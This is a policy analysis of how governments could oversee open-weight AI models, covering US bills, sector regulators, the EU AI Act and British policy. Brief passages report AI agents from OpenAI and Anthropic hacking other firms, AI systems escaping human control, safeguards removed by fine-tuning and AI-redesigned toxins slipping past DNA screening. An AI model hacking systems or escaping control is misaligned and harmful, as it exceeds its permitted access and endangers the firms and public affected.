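Anthropic, the Center for American Progress and the Brennan Center all want Congress to act. Anthropic says any government power to block models should follow a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress would let a president temporarily restrict a model, including an open-weight one, if the government disclosed its reasons and the developer could challenge the restriction in court. It also suggests letting Congress overrule the restriction.

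Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Control over releases | Other main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Government can block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
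| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Federal evaluations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, one Republican backer) | Government can block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

Schiff's bill is the best suited to open weights in one respect, because it requires approval before release, when an order can still work. Trahan's bill would let the regulator block a release but wouldn't require developers to ask permission, so it would be useful against an open model only if the regulator heard about the release in time. Both bills depend on how the law defines a covered model. If Congress wrote "closed" into the definition, as in the August framework, or "cyber", as in the June order, the hospital company could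 publish as freely as it can now.

The SAFE AI draft would give officials the best view of a model before release, since they would work inside the company that built it. Its liability rule would be harder on open-weight developers than on closed ones, because open-weight developers might have to pay for harm done by copies they can't control. Congress would also have to decide who is responsible if a user fine-tuned the copy before it caused harm. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If the current lag between open and closed models holds, open models would match today's best closed ones long before then.

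All three bills would put the new regulator in the department that sent the June directive. They would give the department better legal authority than it had then, but wouldn't by themselves improve its judgment. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will need a sponsor to reintroduce it.

### Proposals to support open weights

Several groups argued in 2026 for supporting the availability of weights, the other side of NTIA's question. Microsoft (2026), in an August letter supporting open-weight models, compares them to open-source software, which the US military and scientific agencies rely on. The letter argues that American leadership depends less on having the best model than on open models spreading through every sector. Microsoft rents out the computers that many customers use to run open models, so it would profit if they spread.

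In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged Congress to preserve access to open-weight models. The group pointed to lower costs and other benefits across industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

The most detailed plan is the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 paper by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer. They think businesses choose Chinese models largely on price, but also because American open releases are one-offs that they can't plan around. The leading American labs don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. They are also asking Congress for an antitrust safe harbor, which would shield them from liability for working together against security threats such as model theft.

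Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose that, in return for using the safe harbor, a lab would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. Competing hosts would then drive the price down toward the cost of computing, as they already do with Chinese models.

This is a clever way to get models tested before publication without a licensing law, because the labs would accept the tests in return for antitrust protection. It would also give outside evaluators a real say over releases. But the release schedule could weaken the evaluation. A lab that had promised a model by June would press the evaluator for a quick pass to avoid putting its antitrust protection at risk. A lab could also keep to the deal by publishing models that barely counted as capable, so someone would have to define "capable". Cooperation among the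 largest labs could also reduce competition at the frontier, even as the open releases increased it everywhere else.

The safe harbor is also voluntary, and it would appeal mostly to companies with frontier models to protect. The hospital company has little to gain from an antitrust exemption, so it could decline the safe harbor, skip the evaluation and publish anyway.

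## Sector regulators and the difference between a model and its use

The bills before Congress focus on the model and the company that built it. Most existing regulators instead have power over particular products, firms or activities, such as medicines, banks or flying, and can act when AI is used in something they already oversee. But the same weights can be used in many sectors at once. Without any change to its weights, the hospital model in the test case could also summarize loan applications, tutor schoolchildren or answer a stranger's questions about viruses.

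A rule about a model applies to its weights, and usually to their developer, before anyone has decided what the model is for, while a rule about a use applies to whoever uses the model. For example, requiring a virology evaluation before publication regulates the model, and requiring a doctor to check its diagnoses regulates a use. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser now at OpenAI, relies on this distinction in a draft federal statute. The draft would give developers one set of national obligations and let states keep their authority over "uses and deployments".

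### The case for regulating uses

Sector regulators know how much harm a mistake can do in their sector. An invented reference that would be a nuisance in a student's essay is dangerous in a prescription. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) argues that financial regulators should ask whether a model's abilities could seriously affect critical services, which depends on what the model has access to and how well a firm controls it. A laboratory that receives only the weights can't assess the model's access or the firm's controls.

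These regulators also already have legal powers. In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into X over sexualized images made with its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission used the Digital Services Act, a law about online platforms, seven months before it could enforce the EU's rules on AI models.

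Regulating uses can also be proportionate. A health regulator could forbid hospitals from prescribing drugs on a model's advice while leaving the weights public for researchers, small companies and everyone else. Publishing the weights barely weakens such a rule, because the regulator can still easily find the hospital and revoke its license.

### Misuse outside any sector

Someone who runs the hospital model at home to learn about viruses has no product to license and no firm to inspect. Criminal law covers an attack, but mostly by punishing people afterwards. The developer's license terms don't help much either. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but China's military allegedly used them anyway.

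Sector oversight works better against frequent, limited harms than against the rare, enormous ones that make people want to restrict weights. Misdiagnosis and unfair lending happen mostly inside regulated organizations, because somebody has to be offering a medical or financial service, whereas a pandemic or a hacking campaign could easily start outside one.

### Defects that come with the weights

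If the hospital model learned a wrong drug dose from its training data, every product built on it could repeat the mistake, and no hospital could trace it back to the training. A health regulator might see a few errors that seemed unrelated, and a veterinary regulator might see a few more. Even if the regulators shared their findings, they might have no authority over a developer that gives its weights away and sells nothing to hospitals.

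British lawmakers have faced a similar problem with cybersecurity. Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* that would require official reviews to consider risks "originating outside the regulatory perimeter". The UK government says the bill will let regulators designate "critical suppliers" to essential services, which would then have to meet cybersecurity requirements.

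Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that a government clause added in October could cover AI developers anywhere in the world. If an energy company built on an open-weight model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. That would be a clever way for sector law to reach the source of a defect, but it seems a poor fit for published weights, because the developer may have no contract with the energy company and may not know that it downloaded the files. A company paid to host the model would be much easier to regulate.

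Some defects also arise after publication. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it, and that standard evaluations often miss the change. A central test of the original weights is therefore weak evidence about a copy that a hospital has fine-tuned on its discharge notes. The health regulator is better placed to insist on a new test of that copy.

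### Repeated tests and conflicting scores

If sector regulators don't coordinate, a developer may have to pay for the same test several times. If ten regulators each required a $1 million security evaluation of the same weights, the developer would spend $10 million to get ten similar results. A second independent test can catch errors in the first, but a tenth adds very little.

Conflicting metrics are harder to deal with. A health regulator might treat a high virology score as a reason to approve the hospital model, because doctors need help identifying infections. A biosecurity agency would treat the same score as a warning. Both could be right, and retraining could not produce a score that was high for one and low for the other. The two agencies could still share the measurement and set different limits, for example by allowing the model inside hospitals but not on a public download site.

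### Three ways to divide the work

A government could leave all oversight to sector regulators. Each would test AI in its own field and enforce its existing rules. This is quick to set up, but it leaves misuse by people at home to the police, and no particular body would be responsible for defects in the foundation model itself.

Alternatively, a central body could test models while sector regulators govern their uses. The central body would look for dangers that don't depend on the customer, such as skill at hacking or designing weapons, and share its results. A health regulator, for example, would then decide whether the model was good enough to use with patients. This would work only if the central body can get the weights before release and someone has the power to act on a bad result.

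Under another arrangement, sector regulators would write the tests and a central laboratory would run them. Doctors and health officials would supply realistic cases and define what counts as a serious error, and bank supervisors would do the same for lending. The laboratory would put all the questions to the same version of the model, so the developer would hand over the weights only once. A House of Lords committee suggested part of this in 2024 when it called for central support teams, stronger powers for some regulators and common auditing methods, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*.

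| Arrangement | Who tests the weights | Who governs uses | What happens to the virology test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulators alone | Each regulator, for its own field | Sector regulators | Probably nobody runs it as a test of danger |
| Central testing, sector rules | Central body | Sector regulators | Central body runs it if it can get the weights |
| Sector-written tests | Central body, with the regulators' questions | Sector regulators | Central body runs it if some agency has the job of writing it |

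A central laboratory could write and run its own tests for weapons and hacking, and run the sector regulators' tests for everything else. That looks better than any of the three arrangements alone. Its main weakness is that many regulators don't have the staff to write a good AI test, so the laboratory would have to help them, and a long queue of requests could delay the tests for weapons.

### Britain's sector-led policy

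Britain came closest to relying on sector regulators. A 2023 government white paper asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles, including safety and fairness, within their own fields. It did not propose a new AI regulator or immediate legislation. The same year, the government founded what is now the AI Security Institute to test models centrally.

Özcan and colleagues expected an AI bill in 2025, but it never came. The King's Speech of May 2026, which sets out the government's planned laws, didn't include one either. According to DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), the government chose to put AI provisions into reforms of particular sectors. Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) describes one cross-sector bill that would make it easier to try out AI products by allowing supervised trials where existing rules "currently slow innovation". In a June debate recorded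 by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, which calls the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes".

The government has since moved somewhat toward central oversight. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced in October that AISI was testing the latest models and that ministers would consider using the cyber bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that escape human control. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised developers that they should "not release the system" if they couldn't control the risks, but no British law let the government block a release.

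The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined this problem in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026). It reported that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither AISI access to models before release nor action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It listed ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of a power to halt deployment and weak safeguards for "irreversible release". The committee thought the government should decide what risks are acceptable and answer to Parliament for the decision. It also wanted a combination of approaches, including targeted regulation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and criminal penalties for misuse.

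In early December, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for independent pre-release testing to become standard for advanced models, including open-weight ones. The next day, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law to require it, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that Britain could lose access to foreign models it needs for its defense if it acted alone.

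His argument is reasonable for closed models, whose developers can refuse to serve British customers. It is much weaker for open ones, because Moonshot can't keep weights out of Britain once it has published them. The evidence on delays is mixed too. Smith cites research which found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Britain had no law on frontier models, so testing requirements of this kind can't explain the 7% there and may explain only part of the 11% in the EU.

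### How the EU divides models from uses

The EU AI Act puts the distinction into law. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models, the Act's term for, roughly, foundation models. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand technical documents, run evaluations, order corrections and fine developers. National authorities oversee most other AI systems within their borders. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also covers developers outside the EU that put a model on the European market, so it would apply to the American hospital company and Alibaba.

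Oversight doesn't always divide neatly between models and their uses. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains that July's amendments gave the AI Office sole oversight of a system when the same provider made both the system and its underlying model. If a developer builds a hiring tool on its own model, the AI Office oversees both, but if another company builds the tool, a national authority usually oversees it. Open weights are made for other companies to build on, so national authorities are likely to do more of the oversight.

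Those authorities were slow to start. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reports that only eight member states had told the Commission about their national contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. The AI Office has a staffing problem. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030.

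The office has at least started using its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. In October, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms, though lawyers disputed whether the Act covered this.

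The EU also has a useful way for problems found in a model's use to reach the body that oversees the model. A company that builds on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office if the developer's documentation or cybersecurity falls short, Yicai reports. A hospital software supplier could report the wrong drug dose this way without waiting for a health regulator to find it.

### Open-source models under the AI Act

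The Act gives open-source models a partial exemption. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a license that lets people use, change and share the model. The developer then doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must provide to the AI Office and to companies building on their models. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

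A model loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. DeepSeek-V3, at about a third of that threshold, would keep the exemption unless the Commission designated it on other grounds. The hospital model might well keep it too, whatever its virology score. The complaint system would then be less useful to the hospital's software supplier, because the developer would have fewer duties to break.

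The Act has no general approval step before release, even for systemic-risk models. The AI Office can order a developer to withdraw a model, but that is too late once the weights have been published. According to Özcan and colleagues, the accompanying code of practice therefore encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards and clear documentation before release. The code is voluntary, though developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

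Users who modify an open model mostly escape these duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally counts as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used for the original, and removing a model's safeguards takes far less than that.

### Private standards in a public law

The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk uses, such as accuracy and human oversight, and relies on private standards bodies for much of the technical detail. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organizations, to write the standards. Their members are national standards bodies, and many of the experts on their committees work for companies. The standards are voluntary, but once the Commission has accepted them, a company that follows them is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover.

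This brings in technical knowledge that officials may lack, but it also gives private committees a lot of influence over partly political questions, such as how many errors a hiring tool may make, and ties the law to the committees' timetable. According to Lawfare, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules because the standards weren't ready. The final amendments moved the deadline for many of those uses from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products will apply only from August 2028. The EU could therefore enforce rules on models before most of its rules on high-risk uses took effect.

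### Whether companies that provide access should carry the duty

Stout would put the main responsibility on the companies that provide access to models. He calls them potential "least-cost avoiders" in Truth on the Market, using a term from law and economics for whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. An access provider sees new accounts, payment details and patterns of requests long before a regulator does. It can cut off one customer without taking the model away from everyone else.

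His main example is distillation. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for each account to look like an ordinary customer's. Anthropic was well placed to find the pattern, but it evidently didn't stop the accounts before they had collected a large amount of data.

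The example also involves a closed model, where the same company develops the model and provides access to it. When a developer publishes weights, other companies can provide access, and the duty would then fall on the cloud companies that run the model for customers. A cloud company would have to pay for the monitoring and turn away business, so it might do too little unless a law made it responsible.

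Someone who runs the weights at home doesn't go through a host, so the developer is the last company able to reduce the risk, for example by leaving virology papers out of the training data or delaying the release of the weights. Requiring hosts to prevent misuse may cost less per customer, but if only hosts had that duty, the most dangerous users would have a good reason to download the model.

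## How the answer differs across five sectors

Sector regulators can oversee hospitals and banks much more easily than they can oversee someone who runs a model at home, so the best overseer varies with the harm. In defense, the government is the customer, so it has a lot of control over the weights it buys but very little over anyone else's.

### Health care

The main fear in health care is that a doctor or patient will act on a wrong diagnosis or dose from a model. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep an unsafe medical device off the market, but its authority depends on what the seller intends the product to do. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes the legal definition, which covers software "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in treating or preventing them. The same weights would therefore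 be part of a device if a company sold them as a tool for detecting sepsis, but not if it published them as a general-purpose model.

Congress also excluded some decision-support software for doctors from the definition in 2016, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The exclusion has four criteria, including that the software doesn't analyze medical images or certain signals and that doctors can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). In January 2026, FDA also eased enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a doctor, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). General-purpose chatbots are outside FDA's purview too, MedTech Dive reports, although nearly a quarter of language-model users in one survey said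 they had used one for mental health.

In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The agency would evaluate "the final user-facing device" and "not the foundation model standing alone", in words quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. For a device built on the hospital model, the process would work roughly like this:

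1. The manufacturer places each function on two scales: how independently it acts, and how serious a wrong answer would be. Advice about poison ivy cream ranks low, and advice about insulin doses ranks high.
2. It tests the finished device on skills such as calculating doses and recognizing emergencies, and on whether users can push it into subjects it isn't supposed to cover.
3. For riskier functions, it gathers evidence closer to real use, ranging from old patient records to a clinical trial.
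4. After launch, it keeps sampling the device's answers and checking them.

None of this is binding yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it isn't draft guidance and doesn't address whether the agency has the legal authority for these ideas. Some legal experts doubt that FDA has that authority for devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments. One of them, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the two scales but asks FDA not to regulate software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative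 AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) strongly favors this trade. Innolitics is a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions, so its clients would benefit, but the idea makes sense for errors that are common enough to count. Sampling can estimate the rate of such errors, though not the chance of a pandemic. Suppose independent doctors check 3,000 randomly chosen answers and find no dangerous error. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of finding none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true rate is probably lower.

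Open weights make one part of FDA's job easier. The agency worries that developers will change a foundation model after a manufacturer has built a device on it. Innolitics once proposed rerunning the tests every night to catch such changes. A manufacturer that has downloaded the weights can keep using the same file.

Finding out how the developer trained the model is harder. FDA suggests that developers could voluntarily give it a confidential file on a model's architecture, training data and known failures, which device makers could then cite. Drug regulation has a similar arrangement for gel capsule makers that don't want to reveal their recipes to drug makers. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the file wouldn't authorize the model for any medical use, and that the device maker would still have to prove its own product safe. FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to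 disclose" this information. A developer that gives its weights away probably has even less incentive, because it has no sales to device makers to protect.

FDA has very little experience with such products. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none based on generative AI. However, Innolitics points to a language-model product from UpDoc that FDA cleared in December 2025. The product uses the model for conversation and a fixed protocol for medical decisions, so the two accounts may differ only in how they define a generative AI device.

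Private accreditation covers some of what FDA leaves out. The Joint Commission, a nonprofit, accredits most American hospitals, and Medicare accepts its accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets federal conditions. In September 2025, it and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published voluntary guidance advising hospitals to test AI tools locally, monitor them and report problems. An accreditor can ask about any model a hospital uses, including a tool that its staff built from downloaded weights and that FDA may never review. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centers already examine their AI tools closely, but it's still unclear who should make sure the tools don't get worse over time. Smaller hospitals have fewer people to do this work, so they would gain most from an accreditor that told them what to check.

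The FDA should probably stay in charge of finished devices, with accreditors checking how hospitals use them. A central laboratory should still test for errors that come with the weights, using questions written by doctors.

### Finance

Bank regulators worry that AI will lead to bad loans, discrimination and missed fraud, and that many banks will make the same mistake at once. They have recently stepped up efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people interviewed for *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026). Their legal powers are unusually strong. Examiners can go into a bank, read its internal documents and order it to change its practices. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and their umbrella group has published a list of questions, documents and risk levels for examiners to use, according to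 *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued SR 11-7, which was the main document on banks' use of models until the agencies replaced it on April 17, 2026. SR 11-7 applied to all the banks they supervised, according to Management Solutions (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that not following it "will not result in supervisory criticism". The new guidance covers a bank's statistical model of credit risk but leaves out generative AI, such as chatbots, and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

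This gap is strange, since novelty is a reason for banks to want guidance. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out the hardest questions themselves. But the gap is smaller than it looks, because regulators can still punish unsafe practices and violations of the law. Stanley (*Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, 2026) argues that banks remain responsible for managing the risks, and Harker (*Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, 2026) argues that examiners can use tools they already have.

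In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for what it calls "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new term for AI. The framework ranks risk by what could go wrong and how much freedom the system has, rather than by how advanced the technology is, so a simple program that can move money may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal memos. The framework creates no new duties for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), but it gives them a good idea of what examiners will ask.

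The 2026 guidance still has useful advice on models that a bank didn't train. Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* accepts that a supplier may not hand over its code, data or methods, and expects the bank to validate the model anyway. Applied to a language model that helps assess loans, its advice would look something like this:

1. The bank decides what the model is for and how much money depends on it.
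2. It learns what it can about the model's design, training data and past performance.
3. Before using the model, it tests it on its own loan applications.
4. If it has fine-tuned the model, it records and justifies the changes and tests the altered version.
5. It compares the model's predictions with which borrowers actually repaid, and keeps doing so as conditions change.

Open weights help with most of these steps, because the bank can test one fixed version as often as it likes without sending customers' records to anyone. Open weights help less with the second step, since few developers publish their training data. The final comparison partly makes up for this, because a bank can learn that a model is bad at predicting defaults without knowing why. But loans can take years to go bad, so the bank still needs good tests at the start.

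Each bank can validate its model carefully and still miss a risk that all the banks share. Suppose ten banks use ten unrelated models to detect fraud, and each model has a 5% chance of missing a new trick. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in 10 trillion. If all ten banks use the same weights, that chance is 5%. Real models are never completely unrelated, but sharing weights clearly makes it more likely that all the banks fail together. A bank can't tell from its own records whether others use the same weights, but a regulator can find out by asking every bank. It has to ask the banks because the developer of an open-weight model has no complete list of users.

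Private bodies have a smaller role in banking. Outside firms validate models, and a nonprofit called FS-ISAC helps financial companies share warnings about cyberattacks. Insurers could also demand good practice, but American Banker cites a report that standard policies leave large gaps in coverage for generative AI, even though the number of American lawsuits related to it grew 978% between 2021 and 2025. The increase is probably so large because there were very few lawsuits in 2021.

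Finance is the clearest case for leaving oversight to a sector regulator, provided the regulator uses its powers. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat doubts that bank regulators will, and has asked them to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

### Biology

Biosecurity specialists worry about general-purpose models, which can advise someone on laboratory work, and specialized biological models, which can design genetic sequences. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using versions of the DNA model Evo to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Those viruses are harmless to people, but the experiment showed that a model can design a whole viral genome.

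No agency oversees all of this. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture decide who may possess the most dangerous pathogens, but their authority covers physical and genetic material, not model weights. Export controls do cover information. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that the Commerce Department controls private technical information about producing pathogens such as Nipah virus, and the State Department controls information about biological agents made for military use. Both departments exempt information that is already public. A company could therefore need a license to show a foreign colleague its confidential test results for the hospital model, but might not need one to publish the weights.

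The controls can even hinder testing. If an American evaluator in Manhattan shows controlled information to a Canadian colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to Canada. Many of the best specialists are foreign, and a license can take a month or more, while AI companies try to finish their tests within weeks. Commerce allows some unlicensed sharing with citizens of 43 countries, but the State Department's rules have no similar exemption for biological agents. Bloomfield and colleagues want both departments to create a narrow exception for approved evaluators. They also see some value in the controls, because the company that developed or deployed a model could be liable if it gives controlled information to a foreign user, which is a good reason to test it first. That incentive is probably weaker for an open-weight model, because users run it themselves.

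Developers can try to make a model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. Evo's developers left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants. But Black and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned its successor, Evo 2, on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people, and recovered some of the missing ability. Results for language models are more encouraging. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) reports that small models trained without text about dangerous biology still lacked that knowledge after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, though they could use the information when it was supplied in a prompt. Leaving out data looks worthwhile for the hospital model, but its developer would have to test how well the omission survives fine-tuning. Developers currently decide for themselves what to leave out.

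Anyone who wants to make a virus from a computer file needs DNA, and most laboratories order theirs from specialist companies. These companies can screen orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. This DNA synthesis screening has a big advantage over rules about weights, because it works whether the customer used an American model, a Chinese one or none. Many companies have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, under a protocol from their industry association. The Biden administration's 2024 framework tied screening to federal research money, but President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it in May 2025. A condition on federal funding doesn't bind a supplier whose customers receive none.

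The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a small nonprofit in Geneva, does some of the most useful work here. It offers free screening software and helps write international standards. In 2025, a team that included Microsoft and IBBIS researchers showed in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. The team helped fix the software, but it still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. IBBIS now decides who may see the most sensitive data from that study, which suggests a private body can keep some secrets responsibly.

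The remaining 3% matters because an attacker can try more than once. If someone orders ten different designs and each has an independent 3% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. But screening would probably flag the other orders, and a company that had checked its customer would know whom to report. Screening also fails if the customer has a machine that makes DNA or finds a company that doesn't screen. IBBIS can't force anyone to use its software.

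DNA synthesis screening works well enough to require by law, but model weights still need to be tested. The government should run or supervise those tests, since it has classified information about threats and can fix the licensing problem for foreign experts. Nonprofits such as IBBIS seem better suited to maintaining the screening tools, partly because companies in many countries have to trust them.

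### Cybersecurity and electricity

An attacker could use a capable model to find flaws in a power company's computers and cause a blackout. Nobody regulates the attacker in advance, but power companies are heavily regulated, so their regulators can do a fair amount to limit the harm even when they have no control over the weights.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order civilian federal agencies to fix known flaws, but it mostly advises private companies. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has more authority over the electricity sector. An industry-funded body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), writes and enforces binding cybersecurity standards for the high-voltage grid, and FERC approves them. State commissions oversee most local power lines. If the president declares a grid emergency, the energy secretary can order power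 companies to take immediate steps. The powers over electricity apply to the companies that run the grid, and neither they nor CISA's powers cover an AI developer that publishes a model.

FERC's ordinary process is slow. In July 2016 it ordered NERC to write a standard on security risks from suppliers, and power companies did not have to comply until October 2020. That took more than four years, at least seven times as long as the lag AISI measured between closed and open models in hacking ability.

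Tests go out of date faster than standards. Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, came out in August 2024, when the best model solved 17.5% of them without help. By February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all of them given enough attempts. Once a model gets close to a perfect score, the test can't show whether the next one is more dangerous. A FERC standard that named a particular test or score would probably be obsolete before it took effect. FERC would do better to say what a power company must achieve, such as keeping a power station's controls separate from its office network, and leave the tests to a laboratory that can replace them every few months.

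Early warnings give defenders time to fix software, but power stations take longer to update than office computers. Suppose a plant can update its control system only during its annual shutdown, and the warning is equally likely to arrive at any time of year. A four-month warning would include a shutdown a third of the time, and a seven-month warning 58% of the time. Utilities would need other defenses when the warning period didn't include a shutdown.

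Private companies have most of the technical knowledge. AI developers and security firms know how AI-driven attacks work, and power companies know their own equipment. An information-sharing center run by NERC passes warnings between utilities. Intelligence agencies know more about foreign attackers, so some of the work has to stay secret. Software flaws, though, have to stay secret only until most users have fixed them.

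The government is the natural body to test the weights and share the results, and FERC and NERC can make sure power companies act on them. CISA could pass warnings to other industries if it had enough staff. The weak point is the White House's exemption for open models, which leaves utilities dependent on warnings from tests of closed models.

### Defense

A model could harm the military if it fails in combat, contains a hidden flaw or stops working because its supplier withdraws it. The public has other fears, including weapons that choose their own targets and surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon exerts control mainly through procurement. In a contract, it can demand tests, a secure copy of the weights and a promise that the supplier won't change them, but this gives it power only over the weights it buys. It could refuse to buy the hospital model, but it couldn't use procurement rules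 to stop the company from publishing the weights.

A dispute with Anthropic has tested how far this power goes. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In February 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded it from government contracts. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, identifies two laws behind the move, one on defense purchasing and the other on the security of technology supplies across the federal government. Anthropic sued on March 9.

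The courts have so far disagreed. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

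The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. That risk depends on who holds the weights. If the Pentagon keeps a fixed copy on its own computers, the developer can't change it, restrict it or switch it off without the Pentagon's help. Grogan argues that open weights suit governments well because "a government that holds the weights commands the capability on its own terms."

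Grogan is right about control, but the argument supports the Pentagon holding weights much more strongly than it supports publishing them. A developer can deliver private weights to the Pentagon under contract without giving America's adversaries the same file. With published weights, the military needs no contract with the developer, although the license may still restrict military use. Meta's terms, for example, barred military use of its models until November 2024, when the company made an exception for American national security agencies. Grogan also wrote that open models had caught up with commercial ones for most tasks, but the best open models still trail by some months. The Pentagon would also have to keep replacing its copy as it went out of date, and pay for the chips and staff to run it.

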